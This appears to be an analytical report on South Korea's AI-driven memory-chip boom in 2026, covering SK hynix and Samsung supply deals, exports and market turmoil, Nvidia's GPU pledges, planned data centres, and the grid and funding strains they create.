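Altman's visit at the end of October 2026 looks like an attempt to get more memory chips, though the evidence is circumstantial. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that Jun Young-hyun, who runs Samsung's chip division, was among the executives Altman addressed. Samsung called the event a seminar on AI and management. Neither Samsung nor SK announced a new memory deal, and SK hynix told CNBC it couldn't confirm Altman's meeting with SK, according to 凤凰网.

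Two days before the trip, Altman described a "very supply-constrained environment" on a podcast. He also called it "quite terrible" that personal computers hold so much of the world's DRAM, and predicted that each memory maker would make about $100 billion a year in free cash flow. Jie thinks that in Korea Altman needed both to secure memory and to raise the billions to pay for the infrastructure around it.

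He was in a weaker position than a year earlier. In October 2025, the letters offered the chipmakers an early share in the world's largest AI project. By the time he returned, Samsung had already sold all the HBM it could make in 2027, and SK hynix's customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise by 121% in 2027, partly because buyers were moving to the more expensive HBM4. A buyer without a firm contract may now have to outbid Nvidia or wait for a new factory to open.

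### The contracts that do exist

SK hynix has succeeded in signing customers to long-term agreements, which are contracts to supply memory for several years. The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion* reports that the company had finished negotiating with about ten customers by late July 2026. In October, SK hynix told investors that it had signed with fourteen, including large cloud companies.

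*SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권, 2026) describes SK hynix's long-term supply agreements, which normally run for five years. The price follows the market but has to stay within a range that the two sides agree in advance. Customers also pay deposits, so walking away costs them money. Together the agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

Five-year contracts with a minimum price are a big change for an industry known for booms and busts. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that this pattern is giving way, at least for now. In the past, a memory maker that built a factory during a shortage often opened it just as prices collapsed. The new contracts make the next factory a safer investment.

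SK hynix described the fourteen customers only in general terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is one of them. The company reached these agreements through ordinary commercial negotiation during a severe shortage. Nvidia and the cloud companies had little need for a president's encouragement to buy memory, though Lee's meetings may have helped the chairmen get to know their customers.

### From contracts to factories

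Chipmakers need more factory space before they can increase output to meet new contracts. SK hynix's newest plant, M15X in the central city of Cheongju, was due to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. The first clean room, a dust-free hall for processing wafers, should open in early 2027 at the company's much larger site in Yongin, just south of Seoul. The Investor reports that SK hynix plans to invest in the high 40 trillions of won (about $36 billion) in 2026, and the company has promised to spend significantly more in 2027.

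SK hynix is hedging against a slump, however. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company will put up the frames of its new factories early but open the clean rooms in phases, bringing in equipment only as demand requires. This is sensible because machines make up much of the cost of a chip factory, and the company can postpone buying them. It also means that a new building in Yongin may not add many wafers for a while.

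More factories may not bring a proportional increase in memory. According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, SK hynix's managers told investors that HBM takes more production resources than ordinary DRAM and that each step to finer circuits now yields less extra memory. They expect the shortage to last until 2030. However, they have an interest in that forecast, since a long shortage justifies their prices and building plans, and Counterpoint expects most of the industry's big new factories to open in 2028.

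### Taking apart the $950 billion

At the San Francisco summit in July 2026, Kim announced that Korean and foreign companies had agreed to pursue $950 billion of projects. The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026) mentions chips, data centres and Naver's plan for AI factories abroad. But SK's $750 billion chip deal and Samsung's $200 billion chip deal already add up to the full $950 billion, so Naver's $10 billion must be either additional or omitted through rounding.

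SK's part consists of agreements to supply semiconductors over five years, including more than $500 billion with Nvidia. *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026) describes the Nvidia document as a letter of intent and says it covers memory and AI data centres, including a 2 GW site that SK Telecom wants to build in Korea.

The data centres make the sum hard to interpret. SK hynix's HBM sales to Nvidia bring money into Korea, while SK Telecom's purchases of Nvidia's processors send money out. If the $500 billion includes both, part of Korea's largest export deal consists of planned imports. Kim described the full $750 billion as chips that SK would supply, which doesn't fit well with Nam's account of the letter. If data centres made up a fifth of the Nvidia figure, for instance, SK's memory sales would be about $650 billion, not $750 billion.

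Samsung signed a memorandum of understanding with Broadcom, which designs AI processors for other companies. Under the agreement, which runs through 2030, Samsung would supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacture Broadcom's processors, and package the two together in a finished part. The agreement isn't binding, as The Next Web's *Samsung signs a $200 billion chip deal with Broadcom* notes, although Kim (2026) called it a contract in the Bloomberg report *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom*.

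The next table converts these totals to yearly amounts, at an exchange rate of about 1,330 won to the dollar, and compares them with third-quarter 2026 revenue multiplied by four. In that quarter, SK hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), and Samsung's chip division had revenue of 147.1 trillion won (Xinhua, 2026, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*).

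| Deal | Document | Total | Per year | Seller's yearly revenue at the Q3 2026 rate | Deal as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK, all buyers | Various agreements | $750 billion over five years | $150 billion | $315 billion (SK hynix) | 48% |
| Nvidia's part of SK's total | LOI | over $500 billion | over $100 billion | $315 billion (SK hynix) | over 32% |
| Samsung and Broadcom | MOU | $200 billion through 2030 | $40–45 billion | $440 billion (chip division) | about 10% |

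Together the two deals are worth about $190 billion a year. South Korea exported $63 billion of chips in November 2026, an annual rate of $756 billion, so the deals equal about a quarter of current chip exports.

The sum of $190 billion a year looks much larger compared with 2025. Korea's chip exports in November of that year were about $17 billion, or $207 billion at a yearly rate, so the sum would nearly double them. SK hynix's revenue was then less than a quarter of its present level. Most of the difference between the two comparisons comes from prices, because the world's memory makers shipped only slightly more memory in 2026 than a year before. The announced sums therefore depend heavily on the prices the companies assumed through 2030.

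### How much of it is new business

SK hynix has supplied Nvidia for years, so selling it $100 billion of memory a year would probably be, at least for SK, a continuation of existing business at high prices.

Part of the San Francisco figure may also come from contracts that SK hynix was already negotiating. On 29 July, days after the summit, the company announced that it had concluded long-term agreements with more than ten customers (Money Today, 2026). These agreements normally last five years, the same period that the $750 billion covers. They account for just over half the company's capacity. Half of SK hynix's current revenue would be about $158 billion a year, close to the $150 billion a year that Kim's announcement implies. This evidence is only suggestive, because prices have risen since July and SK hynix hasn't published a reconciliation.

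More of Samsung's deal may be new. Samsung has only a small share of the market for making other companies' chips, and Broadcom would bring work to Samsung's most advanced manufacturing processes. But the deal may partly overlap with earlier ones. Broadcom helped to develop OpenAI's Titan, so Samsung's HBM for that chip could be counted under both the OpenAI letters and the Broadcom MOU. Similarly, when OpenAI rents or buys Nvidia processors, it uses memory that SK hynix has already counted as a sale to Nvidia. Adding the 900,000 wafers to the $950 billion would therefore be a mistake.

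While the factories are full, a deal with one more buyer can't raise exports much. It mainly changes which customer gets the chips, and perhaps the price. A new deal can still help later by giving Samsung or SK hynix the confidence to equip another clean room. Another $100 billion letter of intent in 2026 would therefore mostly serve to protect Korea against weaker demand around 2028 to 2030, when supply may catch up. That protection would be valuable, but a letter provides little of it if the buyer can drop the deal when prices fall.

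### What reaches the country

South Korea's exports in November 2026 were $121.6 billion, twice those of a year earlier, and chips made up 51.8% of them, according to 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. Computer exports added another $7.1 billion, mostly from storage drives for AI data centres, which brings the share of AI-related hardware to about 58%. That month's trade surplus was almost $49 billion. Exports in the first eleven months of the year passed $1 trillion, which only the United States, China and Germany had done before.

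Customs figures can't show how many of these chips end up with OpenAI, Nvidia or any other company Lee has courted. *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists China as the largest destination for exports of all goods, at $30.6 billion, ahead of the United States at $26.2 billion. Some chips sent to Asian factories will be built into servers for American data centres, while others go into Chinese phones.

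Exports equal about half of the Korean economy, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026), and chips are now half of exports. Chip exports contribute less than a quarter of the economy, however, because their value includes imported machines and materials. The gain is unusual because it comes mainly from higher prices. A country that sells roughly the same amount of memory for several times the money can buy far more from abroad without producing much more, so the boom should raise Korea's national income much more than its real output.

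This also limits the effect on jobs, because a company doesn't need more workers to charge a higher price. SK hynix's revenue rose by 328% in a year, and its workforce can't have grown nearly as much. New factories create work for builders and later for technicians, but the company's main projects so far are in Yongin and Cheongju. Honam, the region the government most wants to help, was still only a possible location when Kim discussed it in June.

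Taxes are probably the main way Koreans with no connection to the chip industry benefit from its profits. Samsung's chip division and SK hynix made about 190 trillion won of operating profit in the third quarter. If the state collected a quarter of that, it would get about 47 trillion won for three months, compared with planned public spending of 821 trillion won for all of 2027. The actual amount may be much smaller because of investment tax breaks and losses elsewhere. SK hynix (2026) reported a net profit of only 39.8 trillion won for the quarter, less than half its operating profit. Even so, the sums are large enough to matter for public services.

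Other industries have had a mixed year. Exports excluding chips rose 35% in November, and exports of 17 of the country's 20 main products grew, but car exports fell 3%. Chips made 99.1% of Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter, while its phone and home appliance businesses lost money (정, 2026, *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임…스마트폰·가전 적자 '극과 극'*). Higher memory prices presumably hurt the phone business, which has to buy the same chips. When the industry minister announced the November record, he promised to narrow the gap between large and small companies and to develop growth beyond semiconductors.

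Shareholders have benefited from the profits. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to them for 2026, with at least 30 trillion in dividends and most of the rest in share buybacks. Many Korean households own such shares, but richer households generally own more, and part of the money goes to foreign investors.

### The exposure

Those households also carry much of the risk. Samsung and SK hynix make up nearly half of the KOSPI, Korea's main share index, which reached 9,385 points on 19 June 2026. On 28 July, four days after Kim announced the $950 billion, the index fell by more than 10% at one point as investors worried about how long the AI boom could last, according to ABC News' *South Korea’s Kospi index sinks more than 9% on heavy selling* (2026). If the agreements had been firm new business worth that much, they would probably have calmed investors somewhat.

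The worst falls in share prices came in the autumn. *Black Thursday* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026) reports that on 15 October the KOSPI lost 7.6%, Samsung 9.5% and SK hynix 11.1%. The immediate cause was high US inflation figures, which had pushed up interest rates, and many of the companies that build AI data centres depend on borrowed money. Record results from SK hynix on 28 October lifted its shares by 11% that day, but on 6 November trading in Seoul stopped automatically three minutes after the session began, according to *AI investment fears spark panic selling in Samsung, SK hynix* (Park, 2026).

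By 20 November, the KOSPI had fallen 46.6% from its peak, compared with 27.7% for the main indexes of Taiwan and Japan and 18.1% for the Nasdaq. Lee Yeon-woo's *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans* (2026) cites the investment researcher Anna Wu, who said the signal to watch was in American chip stocks, not in Seoul. Korea's government was preparing a fund to support share prices, but that fund, the national pension fund and SK hynix could together buy at most 35 trillion won of shares. Foreign investors had sold a net 55 trillion won of shares since September.

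Citi economist Kim Jin-wook estimated that households could lose 563 trillion won on shares in the second half of 2026 and cut their spending by 8.4 trillion won as a result. He compared the effect to an interest rate rise of 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points. The index had only fallen back to its mid-January level, so people who bought before then had lost paper gains rather than savings, unlike those who bought near the peak.

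Share prices had fallen, but the chip trade hadn't declined by December. November's exports were a record, and the contract price of a standard DRAM chip rose from $50 in October to $51. Investors were presumably betting on conditions in a year or two. But there are small signs that customers are economising. Some have asked SK hynix for HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. The company takes this as proof of the shortage, because shorter stacks let customers equip more processors with a limited supply. It could be right, but the change also shows that buyers can adapt when memory becomes too expensive.

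By a rough calculation, if chip prices had been half as high in November and nothing else had changed, exports would have been about $90 billion, almost 50% more than a year earlier, and the trade surplus would have been $17 billion. If chip exports had instead been at their November 2025 level, with imports unchanged, the surplus would have nearly vanished. Korea could survive either slump, but a government that had come to rely on tax revenue from chips would have to cut spending or borrow.

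Long-term contracts give SK hynix some protection, because customers have paid deposits and the agreed price ranges should stop prices from falling too far on at least half of its output in 2027 and 2028. But this protection depends on customers being able to pay. The cloud companies are rich, but several AI companies and data-centre builders depend on investors who were growing nervous in the autumn of 2026. If that funding ran out, the weakest buyers would probably ask to renegotiate, and SK hynix might agree in order to keep them as customers.

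Lee's agreements do little to reduce this exposure, because OpenAI, Nvidia and Broadcom all depend on the same spending on AI. Selling to three of them instead of one protects Korea against the failure of a single company, but hardly at all against a general downturn. The industry minister's plan to develop other exports would do more, though it will take much longer.

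## Processors and data centres brought into Korea

Korea spends part of what it earns from memory chips on processors that use them. The best-known purchase is of more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs, which Huang promised to the government and four companies in Gyeongju on 31 October 2025. Attention has since moved to the data centres that would hold such processors, and their planned capacity has grown from megawatts to gigawatts.

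### The 260,000 GPUs

NVIDIA (2025) divided the processors among five recipients.

| Recipient | GPUs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Government | about 50,000 | Shared computing for researchers, start-ups and AI companies, run by a National AI Computing Center and by Naver, NHN and Kakao |
| Samsung | over 50,000 | Simulating and improving chip production; home robots |
| SK | over 50,000 | Chip research and production; cloud services for manufacturers and robot makers |
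| Hyundai Motor | 50,000 | Self-driving cars, factories, chips inside vehicles |
| Naver | over 60,000 | AI models for industries such as shipbuilding and security |

Much of this is industrial computing. Samsung, for example, wants "digital twins" of its chip production, detailed software models that let engineers test a change before making it on the real line.

Nvidia's announcement puts the government's share at "over 50,000" GPUs in one place and "up to 50,000" in another. The government was to start with 13,000 and add more over several years. SK is designing a data centre that "can host" more than 50,000 GPUs, but that figure is the building's capacity, not the size of an order.

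Nvidia didn't disclose the financial terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea’s Biggest Companies* (2025). A Yonhap estimate, reposted in 新浪网's *英伟达将为韩国供应26万块GPU 与三星电子、SK集团等巨头合作AI* (2026), values the processors at up to 14 trillion won (about $10 billion, or $40,000 each). The actual cost may be lower, because SK Telecom and Naver also plan to install a cheaper model, the RTX PRO 6000. Korea can afford the processors even at the full estimate, since SK hynix alone takes in 14 trillion won about every twelve days at its third-quarter 2026 revenue.

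The price is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Korea got a discount. A place in the queue was probably more valuable, since most countries and companies that wanted GPUs in late 2025 had to wait for them.

### What had arrived by December 2026

The clearest count of deliveries covers the government's share. On 13 November 2026, Bae wrote on Facebook that the government had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 GPUs it is buying directly, and that the other 14,000 would arrive by early 2027. It is obtaining another 15,000 through the National AI Computing Center, according to *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속* (안, 2026). The 21,000 are 8% of the total Huang promised. Bae gave no figures for the companies' 210,000. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver may have installed many of them by now, but they are not required to publish a count.

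The ministry also counts differently from Nvidia. Its numbers are equivalents of the B200, a top model in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. This is a sensible way to measure computing power, but it means the government could reach 50,000 with fewer processors. Nvidia's original total counted each B200 and each smaller card as one.

Bae posted his update because Huang had just left Nvidia. The company announced on 12 November that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect, and named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim head. EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Bae Says Nvidia Reaffirmed 260,000-GPU Plan* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't mention Korea, though Nvidia's chair expected customer commitments to continue without interruption. Hours earlier, Ha had told a forum that he wasn't very worried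 about the delivery schedule, as 이데일리's *하정우 "엔비디아 GPU 26만장 공급 우려 無…韓 지능 수출국 도약* (2026) reports. The science ministry met Nvidia the next morning, and Nvidia confirmed the whole plan. However, The Korea Times' *Nvidia reaffirms planned GPU supply to S. Korea despite Huang's exit* (2026) gives the figure as "up to 260,000", where the 2025 wording was "over 260,000".

Industry observers were less sure than Bae. *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026) reports their view that some of the commitments may have depended on Huang's verbal assurances. Deals that begin as one man's promise to a president have this weakness, but it doesn't threaten every commitment equally. Nvidia earns money on every GPU it ships, so a new chief executive has little reason to cancel sales, but favours are more at risk. Yonhap expected the supply of GPUs to continue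 and thought that the follow-on projects in AI data centres, self-driving and robots would depend on the new management.

Nvidia's production is no longer much of an obstacle either. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so Nvidia was shipping more than 72,000 GPUs a month and could fill the entire Korean order in less than four months. If deliveries to Korea still take several years, the more likely causes are other customers ahead in the queue, and Korean budgets and buildings that aren't ready.

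Part of what Korea spends on GPUs returns to Korean memory makers. Each Rubin GPU carries eight stacks of HBM4, so 260,000 would hold about 2.1 million stacks, most of them presumably made by SK hynix and Samsung.

### How much power they need

Running 260,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs could take about 600 megawatts (MW). The GPUs alone would draw up to 260 MW, since Nvidia rates each at up to 1,000 watts. The servers' other processors, memory, fans and network equipment raise that to 465 MW, based on Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX B200, which draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1,800 watts per GPU. Cooling the buildings and converting the current add perhaps 30%.

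Kim's rule of thumb from San Francisco, 2,500 watts per GPU, gives 650 MW. The true need is probably somewhat lower than either figure, because an RTX PRO 6000 draws at most 600 watts and the machines won't all run at full power at once. Korea's grid should be able to supply half a gigawatt or a little more, spread over five owners and several years. The government's target for AI data centres is about thirty times as large.

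### Huang's second visit and the next generation

Huang returned to Korea in June 2026 for five days (권, 2026, *'숨 가빴던 4박5일' 젠슨 황은 무엇을 남겼나*). Park (2026), in *Dream factory*, considers Nvidia's agreement with SK Telecom, SK's telephone company, the most significant of the trip. The two companies agreed to pursue a joint AI cloud on an Nvidia design called DSX, covering everything from the chips to the running of the data centres. SK Telecom said it would build a gigawatt-scale "AI factory", Nvidia's name for a data centre that trains and runs AI models, in Korea by 2027.

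Observers told Park that the deals gave Korea a long-term road map in chips and physical AI, while experts warned against too much optimism. The 2027 target date alone is a reason for caution. SK Telecom's most advanced project, in the south-eastern port of Ulsan, began as a 100 MW plan and is due to open in the second half of that year. A full gigawatt in the same year looks out of reach, so "by 2027" probably means only that the first part will be running.

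The visit led to priority access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. Bae asked Nvidia for early deliveries on 8 June, according to 이데일리's *배경훈 “엔비디아 베라루빈 GPU 조기 공급 요청”…AI 팩토리 협력 확대* (2026). Seven weeks later, at the San Francisco summit, SK Telecom obtained priority supply for up to 2 GW of data centres, according to 이 (2026) in *韓, AIDC 체급 키웠다...기가와트급 글로벌 경쟁 '첫발'*. By Nvidia's figures, Vera Rubin produces ten times as much AI output as the previous generation from the same electricity, which matters a great deal in a country short of power lines.

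This promise is better evidence for Kim's case than the visits are. But it went to SK, which supplies half the world's HBM and is well placed to ask for processors in return. Size may also have helped, since industry experts quoted by 이 think that companies with the largest data centres get chips first. Either way, SK would have been in a strong position without the president's help, and a Korean start-up with no memory to sell gets no such priority.

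### The data centres compared

Five projects account for most of the large data-centre plans connected with Lee's meetings or the megaprojects. "None named" in the table means that reports up to the end of November 2026 named none.

| Project | Planned size | Owner | Named customer | Power source | First opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulsan | 100 MW at launch, then towards 1 GW | SK Telecom, with AWS | AWS, as partner | None named for the expansion | Second half of 2027 |
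| SK Telecom's plan with Nvidia | Up to 2 GW | SK Telecom | None named; Anthropic may invest | None named | 2027, by the June plan |
| Naver's AI factories | 200 MW; Sejong site up to 1 GW in the long term | Naver, with money from Nvidia and Brookfield | None named | None named | 2027 for the original 55 MW |
| OpenAI with Samsung and SK | Under discussion | Not settled | OpenAI | Not settled | Not settled |
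| Donghae | 2.4 GW | GS | None named | None named | First half of 2028 (100 MW) |

Some of these capacity figures may overlap. In July SK Telecom said it would expand Ulsan to 1 GW and develop more than 2 GW across the two neighbouring Gyeongsang provinces (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). The "up to 2 GW" in its agreement with Nvidia may be the same capacity and may include part of Ulsan, so it is safer to treat that figure as covering several sites than a single building. SK Telecom aims to develop up to 15 GW nationwide.

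It is also unclear how much of Naver's planned capacity will be in Korea. Nvidia and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield agreed to invest $10 billion, and Naver then raised its plan from 55 MW to 200 MW. Naver describes this as a global business, and at the summit the presidential office spoke of AI factories abroad. The expansion at Sejong, the administrative capital, would be in Korea, but Naver has given no date for reaching 1 GW.

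Ulsan is the furthest along. It has a site under construction, a partner with its own cloud customers, and an opening date within about a year. Chey said in September that the expansion was "nearing" 900 MW, apparently meaning the capacity under negotiation with foreign technology companies. SK puts the investment at about 7 trillion won, which is hardly enough for 900 MW. In Donghae, on the north-east coast, the energy and construction group GS expects to spend 12.5 trillion won per gigawatt on buildings and facilities alone, and up to 50 trillion with GPUs and memory. At the higher rate, 900 MW would cost about 45 trillion won, so the 7 trillion must be for the original 100 MW, including equipment.

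Donghae is the largest of the planned data centres and has President Lee's support. He attended the groundbreaking on 28 November 2026 and said the site would help to attract early investment from global companies, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). This suggests that the companies have not yet committed. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) found no named tenant, GPU supplier, financing partner or power source.

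GS plans to finish 1.2 GW of the campus in 2029 and another 1.2 GW in 2030. So far it has begun only a 100 MW block, which is about 4% of the campus and the only part with building and power permits. GS describes its gigawatt figures as planning values. The figures could refer to either the power drawn from the grid or the power that reaches the computers, which can differ by a quarter or more because of cooling.

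OpenAI's experience shows why starting small is sensible. In October 2025 it agreed with Samsung and SK to plan data centres in Korea. On 9 September 2026 Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of its Korean office, told reporters that the project was taking longer than expected because OpenAI now needed a slightly different data centre from the one it had imagined the previous October. He said that the companies were still talking and that he hoped to have good news soon (안, 2026, *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"*). Altman's visit seven weeks later produced only talks.

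His explanation is plausible, since each generation of GPUs draws more power per rack and needs different cooling. But a company might say the same if it were short of money or Korea had become a lower priority, and he gave too little detail to tell. Meanwhile, OpenAI was discussing with several Korean operators how to process Korean users' requests inside the country. If it can rent space for that, it will have less need for its own site.

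If OpenAI's requirements changed within eleven months, designing a building in 2026 for an unknown customer in 2029 is a considerable gamble, though GS can adjust the later blocks once it has a tenant. Lee Gyu-lee reports from Ulsan that even Chey, who has AWS as a partner, fears the enormous investment in AI may earn too little.

### What a data centre brings with it

GS estimates that the first 1.2 GW will need about 70,000 workers over the construction period but only about 1,000 direct and indirect workers once it is running, according to 장 (2026), in *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점*. The buildings and facilities for that phase cost 15 trillion won, or 15 billion won (about $11 million) per lasting job, excluding GPUs. The town can also expect local taxes, and GS hopes that suppliers and IT companies will move in.

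Of the 120 trillion won that the full campus may cost, about 90 trillion is for GPUs, memory and other equipment. Korean companies would make much of the memory, but the GPUs would be imported, probably from Nvidia. Builders and electrical firms would benefit more from the remaining 30 trillion. GS has signed MOUs with the Korean companies LS Electric, POSCO and LG Uplus, and with the American group Honeywell.

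Whether South Korea gains more than construction work and rent depends on who uses the machines. A data centre serving foreign customers exports electricity in a more valuable form, as an aluminium smelter does. One that Korean factories and laboratories can use might raise productivity across the economy. The agreements with AWS, Anthropic and Nvidia are mainly about capacity, and their public descriptions include no share reserved for Korean users. The government's 50,000 GPUs do more for those users, although they would need barely an eighth of a gigawatt of capacity.

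### The three megaprojects

Donghae is also part of a much larger programme. On 29 June 2026 Lee presented three "megaprojects", in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) gives their total as 1,350 trillion won over ten years. Samsung and SK hynix would spend 800 trillion won of this on four new memory factories in the south-west, two each. The government would speed up permits and supply power and water so that the factories could start as much as twelve years sooner than planned, in the mid-2030s instead of the late 2040s. The data-centre project aims for 18.4 GW by 2035.

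Dina's headline figure of $880 billion is the same 1,350 trillion won converted at June's exchange rate. The won has risen since, so at late November's rate the plan would come to about $1 trillion, though nobody has promised additional factories.

The larger totals are harder to explain. *AI 데이터센터 전용요금제 '감감무소식'…1원 차이에 연 87억6000만원* (서, 2026) reports that the government also wants more than 1,000 trillion won of private investment to go with the 18.4 GW. Adding the 800 trillion for the chip factories brings the sum to more than 1,800 trillion, well above the June total of 1,350 trillion. At GS's costs, 18.4 GW would take 230 trillion won for the buildings and facilities, or 920 trillion with GPUs and memory. The June total leaves 550 trillion for data centres and physical AI, enough for the first sum but not the second. The 1,000 trillion therefore probably includes computing equipment that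 the 1,350 trillion mostly leaves out.

Other reported totals for the megaprojects are over 4,000 trillion won and about 4,700 trillion won. Officials have also begun to call regional plans beyond the original three "megaprojects". In November Lee added 23.6 trillion won to a 392 trillion won megaproject in Chungcheong, in the centre of the country, according to a headline in 이데일리. Even if none of this overlaps with the June plan, the sum is only about 2,200 trillion won, less than half of 4,700 trillion. The higher totals presumably cover longer periods, include factories that the companies had already planned, or count some money twice.

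The highest figure, 4,700 trillion won, is doubtful as a ten-year plan given the size of the economy. Korea produces roughly 2,600 trillion won of goods and services a year. Spending 4,700 trillion over a decade would take around 18% of that each year, more than half of what the country normally invests in total. The 1,350 trillion would take about 5%, which is ambitious but conceivable while chip profits last. These sums are mainly what companies intend to spend, and they can postpone the spending.

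### Gigawatts against the grid

A 1 GW data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, so the full 18.4 GW would use about 161 TWh, more than a quarter of the roughly 600 TWh that Korea generates in a year. ZDNet Korea reported a forecast that the large projects, including the chip factories, would add demand equal to close to half of present generation. These are upper limits, since few sites run at full power all year and some will never open. Half of the data-centre target would still use more electricity than many large cities do.

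Moving the power may be a bigger problem than generating it. KEPCO, the state-controlled electricity company, plans to invest more than 72 trillion won in the grid. *민원·인허가에 막힌 송전망…72조 투입해도 건설엔 10년* (이, 2026) reports that the grid's main lines and substations, those of 345 kilovolts and above, take about ten years on average to build because of complaints and permits. At that pace, a line begun in December 2026 would be ready a year after the 2035 target date, while GS wants 1.2 GW in 2029.

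The early sites therefore have to use power that is already nearby. Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026) reports that GS cited the east coast's abundant electricity generation when it chose Donghae. GS also plans an underground line from the local Bukpyeong substation, which may well be enough for the first 100 MW. The later phases would need a firm supply many times as large, which the region's plants can provide only if the grid can deliver their output to the site.

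The same reasoning has changed the government's plans for Honam. Lee had promised an "energy expressway" along the west coast to carry power from Honam to the Seoul area. The megaprojects would add 6.3 GW of demand in Honam, and the government is now willing to revise the later stages of the line, while the first stage, from Saemangeum to Seohwaseong, goes ahead. 김 (2026), in *‘메가 프로젝트’에 전력수요 지각변동…李공약 ‘에너지고속도로’ 수정 불가피*, describes this as an upheaval in the country's pattern of electricity demand. If the plan works, the country could need much less long-distance transmission, because factories would use power near where it is generated. But chip factories and many data centres run day and night, so solar power in the south-west would need backup from storage or other power plants.

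The climate and energy ministry is trying to push data centres out of the capital region by raising the pass mark in its grid assessment there from 70 to 75 points. Projects awaiting a result must also meet the new standard. *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다* (이, 2026) reports that data-centre companies call it unfair to single out their industry. The science ministry has meanwhile drafted an exemption from the assessment for sites of up to 50 MW outside the capital region, but that limit is too low to help any of the large projects.

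### Local consent

Residents along the routes can delay a line for years, understandably, because they live with the pylons while the power goes to someone else's factory. On 5 August 2026 the energy minister met representatives of areas that oppose new lines and offered up to 40% fewer new pylons, more buried cable near homes, a more open process for choosing routes and a share of the benefits for residents. 이 (2026), in *기후부, 전력망 갈등 해법 내놨다…송전철탑 최대 40% 감축·지중화 확대*, calls it a shift towards local acceptance. Buried lines cost much more than pylons, so winning consent this way adds to costs that KEPCO already struggles to pay.

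In Donghae, GS rerouted its underground line to avoid a traditional five-day market area after hearing residents' views. This was an easy concession over a short distance. A new line across several provinces involves many more communities, most of which would get no jobs or tax revenue from the data centre at the end of it.

Parliament has also tried to speed up construction by passing three laws on 20 August that let private companies build transmission lines, previously KEPCO's monopoly, according to 김's *앞으로 민간기업도 송전망 건설한다…‘3대 메가’ 전력수요 대응* (2026). The government wants private capital because KEPCO lacks the money and staff to build everything in time, according to 이데일리's *전력망 적기 구축, 한전 단독으론 한계 민간자본 투입, 정부는 갈등조정나서야* (2026). Private builders may solve that problem, but they will face the same residents, who may be harder to persuade when the line's owner profits from it.

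### Who pays for the power lines

KEPCO's president, Kim Dong-cheol, told parliament on 12 October that the first stage of the power lines to the new chip cluster in Honam would cost 1.4 trillion won. He said KEPCO would pay less than 20% and Samsung and SK hynix would cover the rest (황, 2026, *한전 사장 "호남 반도체 클러스터 전력망 비용 20% 미만 부담"*). State support under the special law on semiconductors could still shift much of the cost to taxpayers.

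KEPCO cannot afford to be generous. It owes more than 200 trillion won, and by the end of 2027 it must cut its bond borrowing from five times the base set by law to two times. It had so few options that it asked Samsung and SK hynix to pay 25 trillion won of electricity bills in advance. The proposal, which would in effect have turned chip profits into loans for the grid, shows how much the state company's investment plans depend on the goodwill of these two customers.

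Deciding who should pay for shared parts of the grid is harder than deciding who should pay for a line to a single factory. At a seminar in Seoul on 29 September, Park Chan-kook, a professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, pointed out that data-centre contracts usually last 10 to 20 years, while power plants and grids last 30 to 50. Suppose KEPCO strengthens a main line for a data centre and spreads the cost evenly over 40 years. If the customer leaves after 15, more than 60% of the cost remains, and other users pay it unless a new tenant comes. Park thinks operators should at least pay for equipment that serves only them, iNews24 reported.

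Shin Dong-hyun of the Korea Energy Economics Institute went further at the same event. He wanted the tariff rules to state that whoever causes the need for new lines should pay a reasonable share of the cost. But he also proposed discounts on connection charges and other fees for data centres that settle outside the capital region, which is in tension with that principle. A discount can be fair where a new site saves the grid money by using power that would otherwise travel to Seoul. Elsewhere, it shifts part of the cost back to households.

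The government has also promised a special electricity tariff for AI data centres by the end of 2026. As of late September, it had published neither a design nor a hearing date. Cho Kyung-tae, an opposition lawmaker, argued that Korea couldn't attract big technology companies without a predictable price. Data centres pay the general commercial rate, which rose 35% in four years to about 173 won per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 1 GW site running all year would pay about 1.5 trillion won.

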